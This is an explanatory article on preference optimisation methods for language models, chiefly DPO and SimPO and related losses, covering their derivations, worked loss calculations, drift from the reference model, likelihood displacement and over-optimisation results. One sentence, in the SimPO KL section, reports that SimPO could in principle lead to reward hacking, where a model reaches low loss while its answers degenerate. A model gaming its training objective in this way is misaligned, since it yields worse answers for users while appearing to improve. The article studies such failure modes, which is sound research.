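# Stability and Side Effects of Preference Optimisation Methods such as DPO and SimPO

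## How DPO, SimPO and related methods work

Preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then shifts the model's probabilities towards that answer and away from the other. Developers apply it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. A group based mainly at Stanford University published Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in 2023, and researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton published Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) in 2024. Both are preference optimisation methods that train on a fixed set of comparisons with an ordinary loss function and need neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement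 learning.

DPO and SimPO differ in how they score an answer. DPO uses the change in the answer's probability since training began, measured against a frozen earlier copy of the model. SimPO uses the answer's average log-probability per token, so it doesn't need the frozen copy. Many side effects of preference optimisation, such as longer answers or drift away from the starting model, depend in part on how answers are scored.

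### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ ($w$ for "winning") and a rejected answer $y_l$ ($l$ for "losing"). Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer proposes an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The rejected answer tells the student to say they had no time and let the professor put up with it. A preference pair records which answer is better but not by how much, and both answers may be poor.

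The answers in each pair may come from the model about to be trained (on-policy data) or from other models and people (off-policy data). For some experiments in *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used data that was close to on-policy. They sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, scored them with a separate ranking model, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They built all the pairs before training, so the pairs no longer came from the current model once its parameters began to change.

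A language model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving each token a probability that depends on everything before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. Each term in that sum is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities regardless of quality. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

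To get a training signal out of comparisons, most methods assume that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that labellers choose between answers according to the difference in reward, with some noise. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives this assumption a precise form:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

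When two answers have equal rewards, labellers are equally likely to pick either. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, labellers pick it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, they pick it 88% of the time. Zeng and colleagues show that the formula follows if a labeller perceives each reward with an independent random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution. The model uses only the differences between rewards, so adding the same number to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. The derivation of DPO depends on this property. The model also implies that preferences are consistent from one comparison to the next. In their survey of the field, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) object that real preferences sometimes run in cycles and that labellers differ from one another.

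### From reinforcement learning to the DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older procedure, and it has two steps after SFT. Developers first train a reward model, typically the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by maximising the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the labellers' actual choices. They then train the policy to produce answers with a high reward while it stays near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model:

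$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The KL divergence in the second term is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. Beta (β) sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The penalty is meant to keep the policy to answers that the reward model scores accurately and to preserve some variety in its output. This kind of training is often unstable, and it is slow, largely because the policy has to generate new answers throughout.

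Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on preference pairs can replace both steps. Their derivation starts from the policy that would maximise the RLHF objective exactly. Dividing the objective by β and reversing its sign turns it into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

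The reward can move inside the logarithm as a factor $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ on the reference probability. The product of the two does not sum to one over all answers, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by its sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, repairs this:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)$$

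In these terms, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model with each answer reweighted according to its reward.

As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. But it can also be solved for the reward:

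$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big] + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Here the cancellation happens. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer, and the two answers in a preference pair share a prompt. When the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other, the term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and drops out. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

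$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The quantity $\hat r(x,y)$ is DPO's implicit reward, the score that the loss assigns to an answer from the model's own probabilities. $Z(x)$ can be left out because Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

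The derivation links DPO to RLHF only at the optimum, and only under certain conditions. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that it requires the Bradley-Terry model to fit the preference data perfectly. The DPO loss also has no separate KL divergence term, and Raheja and Pochhi point out that the KL constraint holds at the optimal solution but does not restrain the policy during training.

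The gradient of this loss shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,w\;\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}, \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)$$

A step against this gradient pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor $w$ is a weight, which is close to 1 when the implicit rewards strongly favour the rejected answer, one half at the start of training, and close to 0 when they strongly favour the preferred answer. Rafailov and colleagues found in their experiments that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

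### The SimPO loss

Meng and colleagues criticised DPO's implicit reward on two grounds. It requires a reference model, which takes up memory and computation during training. It also differs from the likelihood that guides generation, which is roughly the average log-probability per token under the trained model alone. An answer can therefore have a higher implicit reward than another but a lower average log-probability. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs they checked.

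SimPO therefore makes the average log-probability itself the reward:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. This division is length normalisation. A plain sum would put longer answers at a disadvantage, and when the preferred answer is the longer of the two, training would have to inflate its probability to make up for that. Meng and colleagues report that removing the division led to longer and worse output.

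The other change is the target margin, gamma (γ), a fixed amount that the loss subtracts from the difference in rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

In DPO, a pair with equal implicit rewards sits at the midpoint of the logistic curve. In SimPO, the preferred answer reaches that midpoint only when its reward exceeds the other's by γ. Statistical models of sports results use a similar offset to represent home advantage. In SimPO, the offset is better thought of as a training device than as a claim about labellers, because with a positive γ, the probability that the first answer beats the second and the probability that the second beats the first add up to less than one. In the SimPO paper's experiments, quality rose at first as γ increased, then fell when γ became too large.

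DPO and SimPO both have a parameter called β, but its values are not comparable between the two methods. DPO's β comes from the strength of the KL penalty and multiplies a difference of sums over whole answers. SimPO's derivation has no KL penalty, and its β multiplies per-token averages, which are far smaller than those sums, so its β is typically larger. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, with a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) searched β values from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*.

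### A worked example

Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and the rejected answer has 200, and the reference model gives them log-probabilities of −100 and −160 respectively. The policy starts out equal to the reference model. Later in training it might reach state A, where the preferred answer has become more likely and the rejected answer less likely, or state B, where both have become less likely. The DPO loss below uses β = 0.1, and the SimPO loss uses β = 2 and γ = 1.

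| State | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | DPO loss | SimPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 | −160 | 0.693 | 1.620 |
| A | −90 | −170 | 0.127 | 1.387 |
| B | −110 | −190 | 0.127 | 1.541 |

DPO first computes how far each answer has moved from the reference model. In A, the preferred answer has gained 10 and the rejected answer has lost 10, a gap of 20. In B, the preferred answer has lost 10 and the rejected answer has lost 30, also a gap of 20. Multiplying the gap by β gives 2 in both states. The logistic function of 2 is 0.881, and the negative logarithm of 0.881 gives a loss of 0.127. At the start, the gap is zero, the logistic function gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.693.

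The two states are nevertheless very different models. A change of 10 in log-probability is a factor of about 22,000, so the preferred answer is about 22,000 times more probable than at the start in A and about 22,000 times less probable in B. In B, both answers lost probability to other texts, which the pair contains no information about. Researchers call it likelihood displacement when preferred answers become less probable while the loss goes down.

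SimPO uses no reference model and averages each answer's log-probability over its tokens. In A, the preferred answer averages −90/100 = −0.90 per token and the rejected answer −170/200 = −0.85. Multiplying by β gives rewards of −1.8 and −1.7, a difference of −0.1. Subtracting the margin gives −1.1, and the loss, −log σ(−1.1), is 1.387. In B, the averages are −1.10 and −0.95, the rewards are −2.2 and −1.9, and the difference is −0.3. Subtracting the margin gives −1.3, and the loss is 1.541.

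State A also illustrates the mismatch that Meng and colleagues criticised. DPO's gradient weight for this pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, so the pair will have little further effect on training, yet the rejected answer is still more probable per token. SimPO's corresponding weight is 0.75, so it would continue to raise the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With these settings, the margin is 0.5 in average log-probability (γ divided by β). If the rejected answer stayed at −0.85, the preferred answer would have to rise from −0.90 to −0.35 to reach that margin.

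SimPO does not guard against likelihood displacement. Its loss is lower in B than at the start, 1.541 against 1.620, although the preferred answer has become less likely. The loss differs between A and B only because the answers differ in length. Going from A to B lowers the log-probability of each answer by 20, which is 0.2 per token for the short preferred answer and 0.1 per token for the long rejected one. If the preferred answer had 200 tokens and the rejected answer 100, with the same log-probabilities, the SimPO loss would be 0.201 in A and 0.168 in B, so B would have the lower loss even though both answers lost probability.

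### Related losses

Several other methods change one or two parts of these formulas. They are easier to compare with a symbol for the gap that DPO uses, before β scales it:

$$h = \frac{\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The DPO loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, and $h$ is 20 in both states of the example.

IPO (identity preference optimisation) is the proposal of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who worried about what DPO does with one-sided data. If every recorded label favours $y_w$ over $y_l$, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward, and the best DPO policy gives $y_l$ a probability of zero however large β is. A pair that has been labelled once is always one-sided in this sense, even if one labeller in five would have disagreed. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a finite target:

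$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here τ is the strength of the KL penalty, as β is in DPO. The target comes from reading each pair in both orders. The regression target for $h$ is $1/\tau$ in one order and 0 in the other, and the value that best fits both is the midpoint, $1/(2\tau)$. With τ = 0.025 the target is 20, so the IPO loss would be zero in both A and B, and widening the gap further would raise it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that, because the target is fixed, the policy still ranks a pair wrongly at zero loss if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than $1/(2\tau)$.

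KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) does not need pairs at all. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Each answer needs only a label of desirable or undesirable, and a dataset of pairs can be split into twice as many single examples. With $r = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for one answer, the loss is

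$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D - \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{for a desirable answer}\\ \lambda_U - \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{for an undesirable answer}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of answer counts, and β has a similar practical effect to β in DPO. The reference point $z_0$ stands for the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Sampling from the policy would be too slow, so KTO estimates $z_0$ by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same small batch, averaging the log-ratios and replacing a negative average with zero. KTO compares each answer with $z_0$ separately, so it does distinguish the two states of the example. With β = 0.1, both weights at 1 and $z_0$ at 0, the losses on the two answers add up to 0.54 in A and 0.78 in B.

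CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) removes the reference model from DPO and adds a supervised loss on the preferred answer, the negative log-likelihood or NLL term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

The contrast between the two answers is again 80β in both A and B. A and B differ in the NLL term, which is 90λ in A and 110λ in B.

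ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also combines a supervised term with a contrast, and like SimPO it averages over tokens. It works with $p_\theta(y|x) = \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big)$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and compares the odds $o(y) = p_\theta(y|x)/(1-p_\theta(y|x))$ of the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_\theta(y_w|x) - \lambda\log\sigma\big(\log o(y_w) - \log o(y_l)\big)$$

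With the supervised part built in, developers can run ORPO as a single stage in place of SFT followed by preference optimisation.

R-DPO keeps DPO's loss and adds a correction for length with strength α:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta h + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)$$

When the preferred answer is longer, the correction accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. In the example, the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, so the policy would need a larger $h$ to reach the same loss.

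LN-DPO, which Ahrabian and colleagues introduced, divides DPO's log-ratios by length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

DPO already adjusts somewhat for length, since the reference model's log-probability also falls as answers grow, but the authors observe that the log-ratio still varies more for long answers. LN-DPO amounts to SimPO with a separate margin for each pair. Multiplying out the loss shows that this margin is β times the difference between the reference model's average log-probabilities for the two answers (the paper omits the β). In the example those averages are −1.0 and −0.8, so with β = 2 the margin is −0.4, compared with +1 for SimPO. The LN-DPO loss is then 0.554 in A and 0.644 in B.

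| Method | Reference model | Length treatment | Added supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | None explicit | No |
| SimPO | No | Average per token | No |
| IPO | Yes | None explicit | No |
| KTO | Yes | None explicit | No |
| ORPO | No | Average per token | Yes |
| CPO | No | None | Yes |
| R-DPO | Yes | Penalty on the difference in length | No |
| LN-DPO | Yes | Average per token | No |

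### The benchmarks behind the comparisons

Many comparisons between these methods rest on three benchmarks in which another language model judges the answers. Meng and colleagues used the following versions in 2024. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer to each question with its own answer. It reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which statistically corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problem-solving questions and reports a plain win rate, with GPT-4 Turbo judging the model's answers against those of an older GPT-4 model. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo rates each answer from 1 to 10 without a baseline.

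## The reference model and KL regularisation

RLHF explicitly penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, while the DPO and SimPO losses contain no such term. With all three methods, developers want a policy that improves on the starting model without losing what that model already does well. Whether DPO and SimPO achieve this depends on what limits the policy's movement when training minimises their losses on a finite set of preference pairs.

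### What the penalty guarantees at the optimum

The policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z$. If every reward lies between 0 and some maximum $R$, this formula limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ lies between 1 and $e^{R/\beta}$, and so does $Z$, which is an average of such factors. No answer can therefore become more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times more or less probable than it was under the reference model, and the policy can produce exactly the same set of answers as the reference model.

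The KL divergence has a limit too. The reference model is itself one of the candidates for the maximum, and its penalty is zero, so the optimal policy must do at least as well. Its gain in average reward must cover its penalty, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{\beta} \;\le\; \frac{R}{\beta}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence can't exceed 10, but a single answer could still become up to 22,000 times more probable. Halving β doubles the limit on the KL divergence and squares the limit on how many times more probable an answer can become.

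Removing the penalty removes both limits. A policy that maximises expected reward alone puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, a result that Raheja and Pochhi cite from Xiao and colleagues, who call it preference collapse. If 60% of labellers prefer one answer to a prompt and 40% prefer the other, such a policy gives only the first. With the penalty, β = 1 and a reference model that assigns the two answers equal probability, the optimal policy gives the first with 60% probability and the second with 40%. Xiao and colleagues show that the collapse most affects groups with few examples in the preference data.

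The guarantee requires every reward to be finite and every possible answer to have one. On the second condition, Zeng and colleagues note that calculating the optimal policy precisely requires knowing all the available answers. A preference dataset usually contains only two answers per prompt and one label per pair, and DPO has no other source of information about rewards, so both conditions can fail.

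### Preferences that always go one way

The first condition fails when every label for a pair favours the same answer, the case that led Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues to propose IPO. Suppose first that labellers prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ 80% of the time, and that the dataset contains a very large number of their labels. The average DPO loss is then

$$-0.8\,\log\sigma(\beta h)\;-\;0.2\,\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

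where $h$ is again the gap in log-ratios between the two answers. The first term falls as the gap widens and the second rises. They balance where $\sigma(\beta h) = 0.8$, which means $\beta h = 1.39$. The best gap is 13.9 when β is 0.1 and 1.39 when β is 1, so a larger β does keep the policy closer to the reference model.

Now suppose the dataset contains a single label, in favour of $y_w$. The second term disappears, leaving $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, which keeps falling as the gap $h$ grows, so no finite gap minimises it. β changes only how wide the gap must be to reach a given loss. For example, a loss of 0.01 requires a gap of 46 at β = 0.1 and 4.6 at β = 1. In the guarantee above, $R$ is infinite, so $e^{R/\beta}$ is infinite for every β.

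Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in a toy problem with three answers $a$, $b$ and $c$, no prompt, and a policy with one adjustable number per answer. The data contained each pair once, with $a$ beating both others and $b$ beating $c$. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved all the probability to $a$ at every penalty strength $\tau$ they tried, and ten repetitions gave almost identical curves. IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong. If two answers start out equally probable, IPO raises the preferred answer's probability to $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 51% for $\tau = 10$, 62% for $\tau = 1$ and 99% for $\tau = 0.1$.

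Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids this failure, even though it trains its reward model on the same one-sided labels, because developers regularise the reward model, which in practice leaves it underfitted. Its rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can counteract them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

A real DPO run also stops long before the gap becomes infinite, often after one pass through the data, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping limits the damage. Their argument is about where the loss leads if training continues indefinitely. In practice, the learning rate and the number of steps also affect how far the policy moves from the reference model, so developers can't infer that distance from β alone.

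### An answer missing from the data

The second condition fails whenever the data leave out possible answers. Take a prompt with three possible answers, each with a probability of one third under the reference model. The dataset holds one pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$, and $y_3$ never appears. Because the reference probabilities are equal, they cancel, and the gap is simply $h = \log(\pi(y_1)/\pi(y_2))$. The loss depends on the ratio of the first two probabilities and on nothing else. Every row of this table has the same ratio, 99 to 1:

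| Probability of $y_1$ | Probability of $y_2$ | Probability of $y_3$ | DPO loss (β = 0.1) | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.490 | 1.04 |
| 0.660 | 0.007 | 0.333 | 0.490 | 0.42 |
| 0.509 | 0.005 | 0.486 | 0.490 | 0.38 |
| 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.490 | 0.77 |

In the last row, the policy nearly always gives an answer that no labeller has seen, yet its DPO loss is the same as that of the other policies. An explicit KL penalty would differ between them, and minimising that penalty alone would favour the third row. Further training widens the ratio, and in the limit the loss is zero for every policy that gives $y_2$ zero probability and $y_1$ a nonzero probability, however much goes to $y_3$.

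The DPO loss can fail to determine a single policy even when the preference labels conflict. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give an example with two labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other the reverse. The loss is then minimal whenever $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally probable, whether the policy gives each of them half the probability or puts all of it on $y_3$. They also prove a general form of the result. A dataset contains far fewer pairs than there are possible answers, so it can't determine all the probabilities.

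IPO's finite target does not help here. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, only two of which the data cover, and find that infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss. Their proof that IPO has a single solution assumes that the data cover every answer the reference model can produce. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes the weakness more generally, saying that the DPO and IPO losses control the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from its reference value.

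Training won't necessarily find a bad solution just because the loss permits it. If each of the three answers had its own adjustable score, as in the toy problem above, each DPO step would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged, and nearly all the probability would move to $y_1$. In a language model, all answers depend on the same parameters, so a step that makes $y_2$ less likely also changes the score of $y_3$, and the loss does not determine whether that score rises or falls.

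Rafailov and colleagues studied a small case, a tree of choices in which each complete path stands for an answer. They trained a recurrent neural network to choose paths, first by imitating three paths and then on a single preference pair. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss drops to zero once the scaled gap reaches 1, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, often to just a few of them. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings gave different results, as one would expect if the loss has many equally good solutions. The one-pair dataset is deliberately extreme, so the experiment shows that the problem is real but does not measure how large it is in a full-sized model.

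### What β does in practice

In DPO, β affects how quickly each preference pair loses its influence. A pair's gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12 when βh reaches 2, which happens at a gap h of 4 for β = 0.5, 20 for β = 0.1 and 200 for β = 0.01. The same pair therefore keeps pushing the policy for much longer when β is small. This is why a larger β usually means less movement from the reference model in a run of fixed length, even though β doesn't fix or limit that distance.

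SimPO's β works in a similar way on a different quantity. The weight of a pair depends on the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities, and it reaches 0.12 when that difference equals (γ + 2)/β. Meng and colleagues used β = 2 and γ = 1.6 for Mistral-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model that they had taken through SFT themselves, so the difference has to reach 1.8 per token. For a later version of their Llama-3-Instruct experiment they used β = 10 and γ = 3, which lowers this to 0.5. Because the calculation doesn't include the reference model, a larger β can hold a SimPO policy near its starting point only indirectly, by making each pair's weight fall at a smaller difference.

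### How far SimPO moves without a penalty

Meng and colleagues measured the KL divergence of SimPO and DPO models from the starting model at several values of β, and they describe SimPO's as reasonably small. Raising β lowered the divergence for both methods, more sharply for DPO. On Mistral-Base, a smaller β increased the divergence but improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

Meng and colleagues measured KL divergence on preferred answers from a held-out part of the dataset, whereas the KL divergence in the RLHF objective is an average over the policy's own answers. If a policy had moved probability to some unusual kind of text, as in the last row of the table above, that text would strongly affect an average over its own answers but might barely affect one over the dataset's answers. The result therefore shows only that SimPO's divergence stayed moderate on familiar text.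 Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning, but they concede that SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, in which the model reaches a low loss while its answers degenerate.

They offer three reasons why the divergence stayed low: a small learning rate, preference data that cover many subjects and tasks, and the natural ability of large language models to learn from new data without forgetting what they knew. Their later experiments allow a partial test of these reasons. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO at several learning rates, then tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects).

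| Starting model | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Before SimPO | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
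| | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

The Llama results support the first explanation. At the two lower learning rates, the model kept nearly all of its mathematics and knowledge scores. The version trained at 10⁻⁶, which Meng and colleagues released, lost 21 points on GSM8K and 7 on MMLU. They compared the learning rates only after users of the released model reported lower scores on such tests.

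The same learning rate did Gemma almost no harm, so robustness varies from one model to another. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the two models but don't identify it. They also didn't vary the diversity of the data. Both models trained on prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad public collection, yet Llama still deteriorated at the highest learning rate. All of these figures are benchmark scores, so they test whether the models forgot things, which is the practical worry, but they don't measure KL divergence from the reference model.

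### Over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC

The tree experiment was too small to show whether drifting from the reference model makes answers worse. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Each model went through SFT, then one pass over 92,000 preference pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC, at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. They then plotted the win rates against the KL divergence from the reference model, at the end of training and at four earlier points.

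For all three losses, the win rate rose, peaked and then fell as the KL divergence grew. This is over-optimisation, in which the models continued to move in the direction that the loss favoured while their summaries got worse. Runs with a small β, which moved furthest, did best after about a quarter of the data, or roughly 180 of 720 steps at 128 pairs per step. After that, the KL divergence continued to rise and the win rate declined.

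Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curves with a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the quality of the answers, approximated by win rates, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the setting. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and then declines. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in quality more firmly than they support this particular formula.

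At the same β, the 1B model drifted further than the 6.9B model and over-optimised almost at once. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. IPO generally ended at a lower KL divergence than the other two losses, which is consistent with its finite target. But in Meng and colleagues' comparison, IPO scored 3 to 7 points below DPO on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) in all four settings.

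With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six points, so small differences between single runs are weak evidence. The hump is more convincing because it recurred across losses and model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues also found it for DPO and SLiC with Gemma-2-2B on a dialogue dataset. They did not test SimPO, and they left larger models for later work.

To stop training when win rate peaks, a developer has to generate answers during training and have a person or another model judge them, because the training statistics are a poor guide. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's win rate and how often its implicit reward ranked pairs correctly. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because the larger models were better at both. The loss predicted win rate no better.

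### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Stopping early treats the symptom. Huang and colleagues proposed a change to the loss itself in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation even in principle, and add a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(u-1)^2\big], \qquad u = \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

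Because it squares the probability ratio $u$, this divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when an answer becomes far more probable than it was. The derivation then runs as for DPO. Solving for the optimal policy gives a reward of $\beta(u + \log u)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels within a pair. The resulting loss differs from DPO's in one function:

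$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(u_w) - \beta\,\phi(u_l)\big), \qquad \phi(u) = u + \log u$$

χPO uses $\phi(u) = u + \log u$ where DPO uses $\log u$. Suppose an answer starts at its reference probability and training raises its implicit reward by $10\beta$. DPO multiplies the answer's probability by 22,000, while χPO multiplies it by only 8.8, because $u + \log u$ rises from 1 to 11. When an answer becomes less probable, the logarithm dominates and the two methods behave almost alike, so the added $u$ term mainly limits large increases. The full version of χPO also caps the difference between the two rewards.

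Huang and colleagues prove that, given enough pairs, the trained model can do about as well as any chosen policy. The number of pairs needed depends on how thoroughly the data cover that policy's answers, which is measured by a single-policy concentrability coefficient. One such coefficient is the average of $u$ over the policy's own answers, and it equals $1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$, which explains the choice of divergence. If the policy always gives an answer with a reference probability of one in ten, the coefficient is 10. If the reference probability is one in a million, the coefficient is a million and the guarantee is almost useless. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the coverage of every policy that the model could represent, so one badly covered policy is enough to make that bound uninformative.

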